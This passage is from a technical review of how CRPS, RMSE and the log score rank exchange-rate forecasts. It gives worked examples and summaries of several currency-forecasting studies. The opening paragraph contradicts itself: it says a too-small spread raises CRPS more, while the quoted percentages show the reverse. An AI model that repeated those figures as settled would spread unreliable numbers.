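Doubling the spread from its correct value raises CRPS by 16%, while halving it raises CRPS by 8%. But a spread that is 50% too small raises CRPS more than one that is 50% too large (8% against 5%). Because moderate errors in spread raise CRPS only slightly, a model with a somewhat wrong volatility can still have a respectable CRPS.

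The CRPS loss from a wrong spread is not small compared with the usual gains in exchange-rate forecasting, however. If a model improves on the random walk's RMSE by 1% through a better centre, a spread error of about 20% cancels the equivalent gain in CRPS, assuming that the random walk's spread is right.

### A worked reversal

Suppose $s = 1$. Forecast A has the correct centre but a spread of 2, while forecast B has the correct spread but a centre that is off by 0.3.

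| Forecast | Error in centre | Spread | RMSE | MAE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| A | 0 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.798 | 0.656 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1.044 | 0.834 | 0.589 |

Suppose monthly changes in EUR/USD have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5%. Model A is a random walk with a stated standard deviation of 5%. Model B has the correct standard deviation but always expects the euro to rise by 0.75%. A has the better RMSE by about 4%, and B has the better CRPS by about 10%, because RMSE depends only on the point forecast while CRPS also takes the spread into account. MAE agrees with RMSE here because it also depends only on the point forecast. An importer who used A to set aside a reserve would hold about twice as much as necessary, while B would mislead a currency trader who needs to know the direction.

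B beats A on CRPS as long as B's centre is off by less than about 0.57 standard deviations. At that point their CRPS values are equal, and B's RMSE is 15% higher than A's.

Swapping A for B changes the CRPS by −0.066, with −0.092 from correcting the spread and +0.025 from the new error in the centre. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, split score changes in this way for weather forecasts, using the average error of the forecast centre, the variance of its error, and the ratio of the stated spread to the standard deviation of that error. Their formula replaces $s$ in the one above with the standard deviation of the forecast error, so it also covers models whose centre moves from month to month.

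A new version of the European weather centre's model worsened the CRPS of its tropical temperature forecasts by several percent. Leutbecher and Haiden's *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill* attributes 86% of the change to the average error, 14% to the error variance and less than 0.1% to the spread. The same calculation for an exchange-rate model would need only its monthly errors and stated spreads, and would show whether a gain in CRPS came from predicting the currency or its volatility.

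When a forecast's centre is wrong, the spread with the best CRPS is wider than the true one, because it has to cover the error in the centre as well. The best spread is about 12% too wide if the centre is off by half a standard deviation, and about 47% too wide if it is off by a full standard deviation. If a user later corrects the centre, the forecast will still have too much spread. Leutbecher and Haiden therefore recommend also calculating the CRPS after removing the average error.

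### When the rankings have to agree

If two models issue normal forecasts with the same spread and volatility is constant, the model whose centre is off by less scores better on both measures. This holds almost exactly even when one model's centre is off by a constant and the other's is off by random amounts. A constant error of half a standard deviation and random errors of the same root-mean-square size give identical RMSEs and CRPS values that differ by 0.2%.

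Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives more general conditions. Squared and absolute error must rank two forecasters in the same order, given enough data, if four things hold:

- the outcome has a symmetric distribution;
- both models are correctly specified;
- neither has any error in its estimated coefficients;
- one forecaster knows everything that the other knows.

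Patton also proves that, under the last three conditions, all proper scores rank density forecasts in the same order. This is because extra information, used correctly, cannot worsen an expected score, as Holzmann and Eulert show in *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014).

Exchange-rate studies rarely meet these conditions. An economic model based on past exchange rates and interest rates uses all the information that the random walk uses, but its coefficients contain estimation error and its equations are only approximately right. Two rival models, one using money supplies and the other interest rates, also fail the last condition, because neither uses all the information that the other does.

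Patton's application to US inflation shows that the problem also arises in practice. Under squared error, forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff beat those from a survey of professional forecasters, which beat those from a survey of consumers. The order changed when Patton used other loss functions that also have the mean as their best forecast but penalise errors in one direction more heavily.

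Even when every condition holds, two forecasters can have the same RMSE while the CRPS clearly favours one of them. Suppose that half of all months have a standard deviation of 1% and half have 4%, and that nobody can predict the direction of the change. One forecaster knows which kind of month is coming. The other knows only that both kinds are equally common, so always forecasts the correct mixture of the two distributions. Both centre their forecasts on zero, so their RMSEs are identical. Their expected CRPS values are 1.41 and 1.53, about 8% lower for the better-informed forecaster. With standard deviations of 2% and 3%, the difference shrinks to 1%.

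Leung and colleagues' work gives the general relationship. For calibrated normal forecasts,

$$\frac{\text{CRPS}}{\text{RMSE}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + h}},$$

where $h$ is the variance of the forecast spread divided by the square of its average. (They print a constant of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ because they calculate RMSE from individual draws instead of the forecast mean.) With constant volatility the ratio is 0.564. In the example with 1% and 4% months, $h$ is 0.36 and the ratio is 0.484. A model that tracks volatility can therefore lower its CRPS while its RMSE stays the same. Leung and colleagues tested the relationship on simulated turbulent flow, where changes in the spread accounted for nearly all the departures from a constant ratio, although the distributions were not exactly normal.

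### The weight of turbulent months

Changing volatility can also reverse a ranking between models that differ only in their centres. In the approximation above, an error in the centre raises the expected CRPS in proportion to $s(\delta/s)^2$ and the expected squared error by $s^2(\delta/s)^2$, where $s$ is the month's standard deviation. For the same relative error $\delta/s$, a month with a standard deviation of 4% therefore counts 16 times as much as a 1% month in squared error, but 4 times as much in the CRPS. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, prove this scaling for small errors in a wide class of distributions, and find that MAE scales like the CRPS.

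Models C and D forecast the same mixture of months with 1% and 4% volatility, and both use the correct volatility for each month. Model C's forecasts are off-centre by 0.6 percentage points in calm months and correctly centred in turbulent ones. Model D's are correctly centred in calm months and off-centre by 0.8 points in turbulent ones.

| Model | Relative error in centre | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
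| C | 0.6 standard deviations, calm months only | 2.95 | 1.46 |
| D | 0.2 standard deviations, turbulent months only | 2.97 | 1.43 |

RMSE ranks C first because D's error is larger in percentage points, and squaring gives larger errors more weight. The CRPS ranks D first because 0.8 points is a small error in a month when the currency typically moves by 4%.

Which weighting is better depends on the use. Someone with a fixed sum in euros loses money in proportion to the exchange-rate move, so turbulent months should count for more. Bolin and Wallin accept that this weighting can be desirable, but object to it when the aim is to find the model that best describes the data. They simulated 500 series of 600 observations with stochastic volatility and compared the correct model with others that misstated the overall level of volatility. The correct model scored best considerably less often under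 the CRPS than under the log score, which gives equal relative errors equal weight. They propose a scaled CRPS that also weights relative errors equally, and it performed almost identically to the log score.

The simulated volatility varies far more than a major currency's, typically differing from its usual level by a factor of about five in either direction. The CRPS should lose much less with the milder swings of an ordinary exchange rate.

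### Skewed changes

Some currencies rise slowly for long periods and then fall sharply. In an invented example, a currency has a 95% chance of an ordinary month, with a mean change of +0.5%, and a 5% chance of a crash, with a mean change of −9.5%. Both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 2%. The overall mean change is zero, so the random walk has the lowest possible RMSE. The median change is +0.37%.

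Two forecasters simplify this distribution in different ways. One forecasts a normal distribution with the correct mean and overall standard deviation, 2.96%. The other describes only the ordinary months.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, centre 0%, spread 2.96% | 2.96 | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| Normal, centre +0.5%, spread 2% | 3.00 | 2.02 | 1.52 |
| True distribution | 2.96 | 2.01 | 1.50 |

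For the true distribution, RMSE is calculated from the mean and MAE from the median. The first forecaster has the lower RMSE, while the second has the lower MAE and CRPS. The second forecast is closer to the truth in 19 months out of 20, but it assigns a probability of about one in 3.5 million to a fall of 9.5% or more, when the true probability is one in 40. The log score would penalise that error far more heavily than the CRPS does.

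The example also shows why the CRPS is closer to MAE than to RMSE. Under the CRPS, the best centre $m$ for a normal forecast with spread σ minimises the average of $|m + \sigma Z - Y|$, where $Y$ is the outcome and $Z$ is a standard normal draw. This centre is the median of $Y - \sigma Z$, the outcome with normal noise of the forecast's spread added. With no spread, it is the median of the outcome, +0.37%, which is also the best forecast under MAE. With a spread of 2% it is +0.31%, and with 2.96% it is +0.27%. The noise reduces the skew, so the best centre moves towards the mean of zero, but here it stays closer to the median.

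MAE and the CRPS also give turbulent months weights that grow at the same rate. MAE still cannot replace the CRPS, because in the worked example of a ranking reversal, doubling the spread of forecast A did not change forecast A's MAE.

*Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, by Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, provides evidence on how far real currencies depart from symmetry. It tests whether the no-change forecast could be the mean, the median or the mode (the most likely value) of the next day's exchange rate. The data are the European Central Bank's daily rates against the euro for 5,265 trading days from January 2000 to July 2020.

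Each version of the test checks a condition that a correct forecast should satisfy. If the no-change forecast is the mean, its errors should average zero. If it is the median, rises and falls should be equally common. If it is the mode, the density of outcomes should be flat at that point. In all three cases, today's rate should not help predict departures from the condition.

For the yen and the Australian dollar, the tests rejected zero as both the median and the mode of daily changes, but not as the mean. For the US dollar, the pound and the Canadian dollar, they did not reject zero for any of the three. A model for the yen or the Australian dollar might therefore beat the random walk on MAE, and perhaps on the CRPS, without beating it on RMSE. The effect is probably small. With 5,265 days, the simplest form of the median test would reject a zero median at a split of about 51.4% to 48.6%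 between rises and falls. If daily changes were roughly normal in the middle, moving the forecast to the median at that split would lower MAE by less than 0.1%. The mode results for the other three currencies are weak evidence of symmetry, since the mode is much harder to estimate than the mean or median. The tests do not cover monthly changes, which may be more or less skewed.

### Rare large jumps

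Even if the distribution is symmetric, a large jump has more weight in RMSE than in the CRPS. Suppose a normal random walk with a 2.5% monthly standard deviation is correct over 200 months, except for one fall of 8%, the size of the pound's fall in June 2016. That month makes up about 4.9% of the total squared error and 2.3% of the total CRPS.

Now suppose that a competing model makes the same forecasts except in the month of the fall, when it happens to forecast −1%. That one forecast improves its RMSE by 0.57% and its CRPS by 0.35%. Published gains over the random walk are often only one or two percent, so a few such months could decide a ranking, and fewer would be needed under RMSE than under CRPS.

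The CRPS limits the effect of a large miss without removing it. Bolin and Wallin give an example with two observations, where both models predict the first one correctly on average but one model is ten times sharper. The sharper model misses the second observation by 4.5 units and the other misses it by 4.4. The sharper model has the worse average CRPS, 2.02 against 1.97, and the worse RMSE, 3.18 against 3.11. The two measures agree here only because the large miss outweighs the sharper model's advantage in CRPS on the first observation.

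## What exchange-rate studies have found

Few exchange-rate studies report the CRPS and RMSE for the same forecasts and the same random walk. Fan and colleagues do so for the pound and find that the two measures nearly always agree on which models beat the random walk, while the log score disagrees with both. Other studies find that density forecasts beat the random walk when point forecasts do not, but several of them use a random walk benchmark with a constant or badly chosen spread.

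### The pound against the dollar, 2000 to 2017

Fan and colleagues use end-of-month rates and tabulate their 200 forecasts at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. The benchmark is a random walk with stochastic volatility. They use seven predictors, one at a time:

- the interest-rate gap between the two countries
- a Taylor-rule gap, which weights the inflation difference by 1.5 and the output-gap difference by 0.5
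- relative price levels (purchasing power parity)
- the monetary model's combination of money supply and output
- monthly changes in the price of oil, gold or copper

Each predictor appears in five versions. Three are the linear models with an expanding, 100-month or 50-month window. In the other two, a coefficient can stay nearly constant for years and then change, gradually or suddenly. The "flexible" version can also switch a coefficient to exactly zero and back. When all its coefficients are zero, it is a random walk with stochastic volatility, so it can return to the benchmark in any month.

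At each horizon, the model with the lowest RMSE also has the lowest CRPS, and it is always a flexible model. The table gives log-score leads as totals over the 200 months.

| Horizon | Best predictor by RMSE and CRPS | RMSE against random walk | CRPS against random walk | Log-score lead | Best predictor by log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Interest rates | −1.6% | −1.8% | 3.5 | Price levels (3.8) |
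| 3 months | Price levels | −2.6% | −2.1% | 5.2 | Price levels |
| 6 months | Oil price | −1.8% | −2.0% | 3.1 | Gold price (3.7) |
| 12 months | Taylor rule | −3.1% | −2.7% | 6.0 | Taylor rule |

Fan and colleagues treat a log-score lead above 3 as strong evidence, since it makes the observed outcomes about 20 times as likely under the model as under the random walk. But the best predictor differs at every horizon, so the differences between the seven flexible models may be mostly noise. Choosing the best model after seeing the results also exaggerates the gain. Across all seven models and four horizons, CRPS improves by 0.4% to 2.7%, and few pairwise tests on squared errors were significant.

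RMSE and the CRPS also usually agree on models other than the winners. Across seven predictors, five versions of each and four horizons, they rank the model and the random walk in the same order in 133 of 140 comparisons. In two others, the RMSE is tied to four decimal places. The remaining five conflict, but the differences are about 0.4% or less. Three of those five are the linear copper-price models at six months, whose RMSE is about 0.25% better than the random walk's and whose CRPS is 0.3% to 0.4% worse.

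RMSE and the CRPS rank the flexible models similarly. For one-month-ahead forecasts, the rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.86, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The rank correlation between the CRPS and log score orderings is −0.07 at the same horizon. The oil-price model ranks third on the CRPS, second on RMSE and last on the log score.

The log score disagrees most about the linear models. A linear model beat the random walk on CRPS in 20 of the 140 comparisons and lost on the log score in all 20. The oil-price models one month ahead are a good example:

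| Version of the oil-price model | RMSE | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, expanding window | −1.0% | −1.0% | −26.7 |
| Linear, last 100 months | −1.0% | −0.8% | −2.0 |
| Linear, last 50 months | −1.0% | −1.0% | −2.0 |
| Changing coefficients, no switch to zero | +2.5% | +2.4% | −6.2 |
| Flexible | −1.3% | −1.5% | +2.2 |

All figures are relative to the random walk. The three linear versions have almost identical RMSEs, so the centres of their forecasts were about equally accurate, and their CRPSs also differ little. However, the expanding-window version loses 25 log points more than the others. At every horizon, and whichever economic theory supplies the predictor, expanding-window models lose 24 to 31 log points and rolling-window models lose 0.6 to 7. The cause must therefore be something the expanding-window models share, most likely a forecast spread that adjusts too slowly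 to calm and turbulent periods.

The length of the estimation window affects RMSE surprisingly little. A coefficient estimated from 50 months should be much noisier than one estimated from 130 or more, but for each predictor the three RMSEs are within 0.06 percentage points of each other. Changing the window may have changed little except the spread of the forecast densities.

The model confidence sets, which keep every model that could plausibly be the best, again show the CRPS agreeing more closely with squared error than with the log score. For one-month-ahead forecasts, the set based on squared error kept all seven expanding-window models, the one based on the CRPS kept six, and the one based on the log score kept none. The random walk ranked fourteenth on both squared error and the CRPS, but eighth on the log score.

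The models' ranks in the one-month CRPS confidence set do not exactly follow their average gains. The flexible gold-price model ranks first, although its average gain was the smallest of the seven flexible models. The interest-rate model had the largest average gain but ranks sixth. The ranking probably depends on how steady a gain is as well as its size.

When coefficients could change but could not switch to zero, the changes made the forecasts worse on all three measures, for every predictor and horizon. The price-level model at six months had the worst results, with an RMSE 17.7% above the random walk's and a CRPS 11.2% above. A few very large errors would explain why the RMSE gap was larger. Being able to ignore a predictor completely may therefore matter more than which predictor is used.

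Fan and colleagues report that their conclusions extend to the Canadian dollar and the yen.

### A random walk with too wide a spread

Abbate and Marcellino studied nine currencies against the US dollar: the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand dollars, the Swiss franc, the euro (the German mark before 1999), the pound, the yen, the Norwegian krone and the Swedish krona. They forecast the level of each exchange rate 1 to 24 months ahead, starting in February 1986. The sample ends in June 2015 according to their text, but in June 2013 according to the captions of their error tables.

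One study compared five models with the random walk. One model treats each currency separately, with coefficients and volatility that change over time. Two forecast all nine currencies jointly, with either changing or constant parameters. The other two add interest rates, inflation and industrial production to the joint models.

No model had a lower squared error than the random walk for every currency and horizon. The error table is headed RMSFE but gives ratios of mean squared errors. The best ratio at one month over the full sample was 0.95, an RMSE improvement of about 2.5%, from the joint model with changing parameters for the Norwegian krone and the New Zealand dollar. The single-currency model had significant gains for the Australian dollar (0.96) and the euro (0.98).

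These gains may arise because the exchange rates are monthly averages of daily rates. If the daily rate is a random walk, changes in its monthly averages have a correlation of about 0.25 from one month to the next. A model that uses last month's change can then cut the squared error by about 6% at one month and by less than 1% at six months. Abbate and Marcellino's significant gains are 2% to 5% at one month and disappear at longer horizons.

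Two years ahead, the joint model with changing parameters had squared errors 39% to 97% higher than the random walk's for eight of the nine currencies, and 6% lower for the yen. Adding economic variables raised the errors for every currency, to as much as three times the random walk's for the Swiss franc.

The density results look very different. Abbate and Marcellino write that all the models systematically beat the random walk on the log score, so they leave that comparison out of their charts. But their interval table suggests that the random walk was easy to beat because its intervals were much too wide. Its 68% interval one month ahead contained 100% of outcomes, to the nearest percent, for all nine currencies. With about 350 forecasts per currency, at most one outcome for each currency fell outside the interval, when more than 100 were expected to.

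Abbate and Marcellino say only that the benchmark is a random walk whose standard deviation they re-estimate every month. Its coverage suggests that they used the same spread at every horizon. If the spread had grown with the horizon, as a random walk's should, coverage would have been equally excessive at every horizon. Instead, coverage falls as the horizon lengthens, closely matching what a fixed spread would produce. The table sets this fixed spread to match the median coverage at 24 months, and assumes that monthly changes are normal and independent.

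| Horizon | Median coverage of the 68% interval | Coverage implied by a fixed spread | Fixed spread as a multiple of the correct one | Resulting increase in expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 100% | 6.7 | 189% |
| 6 months | 98% | 99% | 2.7 | 39% |
| 12 months | 94% | 95% | 1.9 | 15% |
| 24 months | 83% | 83% | 1.4 | 3% |

The standard deviation is most likely that of the exchange rate's level over the whole sample, not of its monthly changes. With a spread 6.7 times too wide, the random walk would have almost three times the CRPS of a correctly specified one, and its log score would be about 1.4 points a month lower, or 500 over the sample. Even a point forecast of no change would do far better on CRPS, with an expected score 41% above the correct density's. Almost any reasonable density would beat this benchmark at one month, whether or not its model contained useful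 economic information. At 24 months the benchmark's disadvantage is much smaller.

Comparisons among the five models are more informative because they do not depend on the benchmark. Here too the point and density results differ. For the Australian dollar at one month, the single-currency model had the lowest squared error but the worst log score of the five. At two years, the joint model with changing parameters had the best log scores for about half the currencies, despite its large squared errors. Its advantage came in the volatile decade from 2000 to 2010.

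Abbate and Marcellino then removed one kind of change at a time from the joint model. Fixing the coefficients changed its total log score for the nine currencies by a few points, while keeping the volatility nearly constant lowered the score by hundreds. Most of the flexible model's gain therefore came from estimating the spread better.

Balke, Ma and Wohar (2013) improved on the random walk's density forecasts with Taylor-rule models and semiparametric intervals, which leave part of the distribution's shape unspecified.

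The journal version, *Point, interval and density forecasts of exchange rates* (2018), has the same main conclusions.

### Weights based on the CRPS

Abbate and Marcellino calculate the CRPS of each model but do not tabulate it, so their study gives no relative CRPS against the random walk. They use the scores to combine the models. With $\Gamma_{j,\tau}$ for the inverse of model $j$'s CRPS in month $\tau$, the weight of model $j$ is

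$$w_{j,t} = \frac{\sum_{\tau=t-60}^{t}\Gamma_{j,\tau}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{\tau=t-60}^{t}\Gamma_{i,\tau}}.$$

A model with a lower CRPS over roughly the last five years gets a higher weight, but the effect is small. For example, if two models have average scores of 1.40 and 1.47 percentage points and the weights are proportional to the inverse of those averages, the better model gets 51% and the other 49%.

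The formula can also mean inverting each month's CRPS and then summing the inverses, which can change which forecast gets more weight. In the five invented months used earlier, the normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2.5% had a better average CRPS than the one with 1.5%. Inverting the averages gives the wider forecast 51% of the weight, but summing the monthly inverses gives it only 47%, because quiet months dominate the sum. It is unclear from the text which version Abbate and Marcellino used.

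At one month, the single-currency model mostly had a lower weight than the other four models, whose weights were similar. Its weight increased from about 2005, as volatility rose. At two years, the joint model with changing parameters had the highest average weight, especially in the early 1990s and from 2000 to 2010. Models with economic variables generally had lower weights than the same models without them.

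Weights chosen to produce good density forecasts gave point forecasts that were at best slightly better than the random walk's. At one month, the combination of all five models had a mean squared error 0.97 to 1.00 times the random walk's, so its RMSE was at most 1.5% lower. At twelve months, its only significant gain was for the yen, with a ratio of 0.92, and it did worse than the random walk for the Canadian dollar, with a ratio of 1.16.

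### What the forecasts were worth to an investor

Abbate and Marcellino also tested the forecasts in a trading exercise. Each month, a US investor divides wealth between US and foreign bonds. The bonds are safe in their own currencies, so all the risk comes from exchange rates. The investor uses a model's forecast means, variances and covariances to choose the portfolio with the highest expected return at a target volatility of 10% a year. The benchmark investor assumes exchange rates follow a random walk and holds only the US bond.

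| Strategy | Average return (%) | Standard deviation (%) | Sharpe ratio | Reported fee (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 4.92 | 2.68 | 1.83 | – |
| Single currency, changing parameters | 4.96 | 2.85 | 1.74 | 0.17 |
| Joint, changing parameters | 5.04 | 2.95 | 1.71 | 0.32 |
| Joint, constant parameters | 4.90 | 2.85 | 1.72 | 0.11 |
| Joint with economic variables, changing parameters | 5.07 | 3.03 | 1.68 | 0.43 |
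| Joint with economic variables, constant parameters | 4.95 | 2.89 | 1.72 | 0.19 |
| Combination of all five models | 5.05 | 2.87 | 1.76 | 0.28 |

The random walk has the highest Sharpe ratio, partly because the ratio here is defined as the average return divided by its standard deviation. The usual ratio first subtracts the safe return, which makes up nearly all of the return in every row.

The fee is the most that an investor with a given aversion to risk would pay each year to switch from the random walk. The fees look too high, even though Abbate and Marcellino do not consider them economically large. Their investor prefers higher average returns and lower variance, so would never pay more for a riskier strategy than the extra return it brings. The model with the highest fee adds 0.15 points of return and more risk, but its fee is 0.43. The joint model with constant parameters has a lower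 return and higher risk than the random walk, but its fee is still positive. Every fee in the table fails this check, so the fees and the returns cannot both have been calculated as described.

The returns are harder to dispute, and none differs from the random walk's by more than 0.15 points a year, so the exercise gives little reason to prefer any of the models to the random walk for trading. Trading depends heavily on the forecast mean, where the models had little advantage. An importer setting aside a reserve against a fall in their own currency would depend much more on the forecast's spread.

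### Combining models

The clearest conflicts between point and density results appear in forecast combinations. Fan and colleagues combined the forecasts of their seven linear models and tested the result on the 100 months from March 2009 to June 2017. Their own method gives each model a weight that can change over time or become zero. At most horizons it was slightly worse than the random walk on every measure. One month ahead, its RMSE was 2.0% higher than the random walk's and its CRPS 5.0% higher.

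At three horizons it had the better RMSE:

| Horizon | RMSE against random walk | CRPS against random walk | Log score against random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | −1.0% | +0.8% | −1.8 |
| 10 months | −1.6% | −1.6% | −2.5 |
| 11 months | −0.5% | +0.6% | −1.8 |

The CRPS agreed with RMSE only at ten months, and the random walk had the better log score at all twelve horizons. Fan and colleagues write that the combination's RMSE is lower than the random walk's beyond nine months. At twelve months, however, it is 0.4% higher.

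They also tested Bayesian predictive synthesis, an existing method that treats each model as an expert and learns how to correct and weight it. At eleven months its RMSE was 0.2% better than the random walk's, but its CRPS was 21% worse. This is the largest reversal between the two measures in their tables, but the CRPS is hard to reconcile with the log score. A normal forecast with the same centre would need a spread about 2.2 times too wide to raise the CRPS that much. That should also lower the log score by about 39 points over 100 months, but it fell by only 2. The CRPS and log score may therefore come from different approximations of the forecast distribution.

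Wu and Griffin combined 32 models for nine currencies in two ways, using the same synthesis method for the wider combination. The other combination is a pool, a weighted average of the models' distributions. Its weights depend on each model's past log scores, with recent months counting for more. All the models forecast the currencies jointly and use interest-rate differences as a predictor. The comparison does not include a random walk, so the results show which combination was better but not whether either was worth using.

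The table compares the two combinations. The comparison covers 222 months, judging by the coverage percentages, although the settings table gives 312.

| Currency | RMSE of synthesis against pool | Log score of synthesis minus pool, per month | Coverage of 90% interval, pool | Coverage of 90% interval, synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar | +0.3% | −0.010 | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| Canadian dollar | −0.7% | +0.010 | 88.3% | 92.3% |
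| Euro | −2.1% | −0.032 | 91.9% | 93.7% |
| Yen | −2.3% | −0.019 | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| New Zealand dollar | −0.8% | −0.009 | 91.4% | 93.7% |
| Norwegian krone | −1.7% | +0.016 | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| Swedish krona | −0.6% | −0.024 | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| Swiss franc | −3.3% | −0.015 | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| Pound | 0.0% | −0.029 | 92.8% | 95.9% |

The synthesis has the lower RMSE for seven currencies, but the pool has the better log score for five of those seven. The synthesis's wide intervals also changed slowly. For the pound, its interval barely changed during the turbulence of 2008–09, while the pool's widened sharply and then narrowed again.

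Wu and Griffin do not report the pool's CRPS for these 222 months, but the formulas for normal forecasts allow a rough comparison with the synthesis. For the Swiss franc, the synthesis's 90% interval covered 96.4% of outcomes, which implies a spread about 27% too wide and raises its CRPS by 1.7%. The pool's spread is about 9% too wide, which raises its CRPS by 0.2%. The synthesis's better centre lowers its CRPS by 3.3%, so its CRPS should be roughly 2% lower than the pool's. The same reasoning implies that the synthesis's log score should be about 0.010 a month worse than the pool's, close to the 0.015 that Wu and Griffin report. For the franc, the CRPS would probably rank the two forecasts in the same order as RMSE and the opposite order to the log score, as it did for Fan and colleagues' linear models.

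The synthesis's CRPS is nearly proportional to its RMSE across the nine currencies. The ratio of CRPS to RMSE ranges from 0.547 to 0.568, compared with 0.564 for a calibrated normal forecast with constant volatility. Most of the difference in CRPS between currencies therefore comes from differences in volatility. The New Zealand dollar has the highest CRPS, at 2.10 percentage points, and the pound has the lowest, at 1.42.

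### Correcting the spread

Wu and Griffin tried six methods of recalibrating the forecast probabilities. Two estimate a single correction from all past data, and four let the correction change over time. Their tables give the score itself for the original forecast but the improvement in score for each method, so a positive entry is good even for the CRPS, where lower scores are better. For the Canadian dollar, the original pool's CRPS is 0.0139 and one method's entry is −0.0003, so that method raised the CRPS to 0.0142, about 2% worse.

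Over the full evaluation period, recalibrating the pool improved its CRPS very little. The only improvement significant at the 5% level was 0.0001 for the yen, or 0.6% of the original score. The yen pool was also the worst calibrated. It passed only two of six calibration tests before recalibration, and every method raised that to five.

The synthesis could improve more because its spread was wider. For the euro, the yen and the Swiss franc, the best corrections significantly raised the log score, by 0.043 to 0.051 a month, or roughly 10 log points per currency over 222 months. The CRPS improved by about 2% for the same currencies, but not significantly at the 5% level. For the Swedish krona, one method made the CRPS 4% worse. As the formula for a wrong spread suggests, a spread that is 20% too wide has a fairly small effect on the CRPS and a larger one on the log score.

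### Weekly and intraday forecasts

Two older studies compared density forecasts with the random walk without using the CRPS. Sarno and Valente (2004), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models and Currency Risk*, used weekly data on eight currencies against the dollar from January 1985 to December 2003. They estimated their models on data through 1995 and forecast one week ahead for 1996 to 2003.

The predictors are forward exchange rates for contracts of 4, 13, 26 and 52 weeks. The gap between the forward and spot rates reflects the difference between the two countries' interest rates and tends to be stable over time, so it may help to predict the spot rate. One model is linear in these gaps. The other switches between three regimes with different coefficients and volatilities. The benchmark is a random walk with drift and normally distributed changes of constant variance.

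Sarno and Valente checked each forecast by calculating the probability it had given to a change at or below the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test rejected the random walk and the linear model for all of the eight currencies except the New Zealand dollar. It did not reject the regime-switching model for any currency.

Sarno and Valente then compared the models directly with a test by Corradi and Swanson. The test averages the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probability and the true one over many thresholds. Apart from a constant factor and the limited range of thresholds, this average is the part of the expected CRPS that depends on the forecast. The regime-switching model was significantly closer to the true distribution than both competitors for most currencies. Its advantage should therefore appear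 in the CRPS, although Sarno and Valente do not report it.

The models' advantage over the random walk probably comes from volatility. Sarno and Valente found no significant skewness or excess kurtosis in the transformed outcomes for any model, including the random walk, so the random walk's forecasts must be wrong in their mean or variance. They attribute the shifts between regimes largely to changes in variance, which their random walk cannot follow. A random walk with stochastic volatility would have been a harder benchmark to beat.

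Sarno and Valente also forecast value at risk one week ahead for a portfolio spread evenly across currencies. Value at risk is the loss that the portfolio should exceed only 5% or 1% of the time. The regime-switching model, which had the better density forecasts, estimated the chance of large losses better than the other two models.

Point and density forecasts mostly agree in this line of work. Sarno and Valente cite a 2003 study by Clarida and others in which a similar regime-switching model also beat the random walk on point forecasts from 1996 to 1998. The regime-switching model improved on the linear model's point forecasts by only about 10% at four weeks. Sarno and Valente suggest that measures of point accuracy may not show everything nonlinear models can do.

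In *Can the Random Walk Model be Beaten in Out-Of-Sample Density Forecasts?*, Hong, Li and Zhao (2007) used harder benchmarks. They forecast intraday changes in the euro and the yen against the dollar, and compared many nonlinear time-series models with a plain random walk and with versions that had GARCH volatility and Student t shocks. Some of the more complex models, including regime-switching ones, gave better density forecasts than all of these random walks. Hong and colleagues contrast this with forecasts of the mean, where the random walk usually wins. Since some of their benchmarks already had changing volatility and fat tails, the gains are less likely to be due to a poor spread in the benchmark than in studies with constant-variance benchmarks. They tested whether the densities were correctly specified, so their results don't show how large the gain would be in CRPS.

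### Where point and density results agreed

The table leaves out the hourly study of the US–Canadian dollar rate, which has no density benchmark.

| Study and forecasts | Comparison | Point result | Density result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, flexible models for the pound | Random walk with stochastic volatility | RMSE 0.2% to 3.1% lower | CRPS 0.4% to 2.7% lower, log score 2.2 to 6.0 points higher | Yes, on all three measures |
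| Fan and colleagues, linear oil-price model, expanding window, one month | Same random walk | RMSE 1.0% lower | CRPS 1.0% lower, log score 26.7 points lower | RMSE and CRPS agree, log score does not |
| Fan and colleagues, their own combination, 5 and 11 months | Same random walk | RMSE 1.0% and 0.5% lower | CRPS 0.8% and 0.6% higher | No |
| Abbate and Marcellino, five models for nine currencies | Random walk with far too wide a spread at one month | No consistent gain | All models better on log score, no CRPS ratio reported | No, probably because of the benchmark |
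| Wu and Griffin, synthesis for nine currencies | Another combination of the same models | RMSE lower for seven currencies, tied for one | Log score lower for seven currencies | Yes for three currencies, no for five, one RMSE tie |
| Sarno and Valente, regime-switching model, weekly | Random walk with constant variance | Better in an earlier study of a similar model | Closer to the true distribution for most currencies | Yes |
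| Hong and colleagues, regime-switching models, intraday | Random walks, some with GARCH and Student t shocks | Random walk usually wins in earlier studies | Better densities than every random walk | No |

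## What the CRPS can miss

The log score and the CRPS both rank the true distribution first on average, but they often rank imperfect forecasts differently. For exchange rates, they differ mostly on the spread and the tails, where the CRPS penalizes some costly mistakes only lightly.

### A wrong spread under the log score

The log score of a density forecast is the logarithm of its density at the outcome, with higher better. Suppose the true change is normal with standard deviation $s$, and a forecast has the right centre but a spread of $rs$. Its log score is $-\ln(rs\sqrt{2\pi}) - y^2/(2r^2s^2)$, and $y^2$ averages $s^2$. Compared with the correct forecast, the expected loss is

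$$\ln r + \frac{1}{2r^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Doubling the forecast's spread worsens the log score by 0.32 log points a month and halving it by 0.81, so the log score penalises overconfidence more. The CRPS penalises excess width more, worsening by 16% when the spread is doubled and 8% when it is halved.

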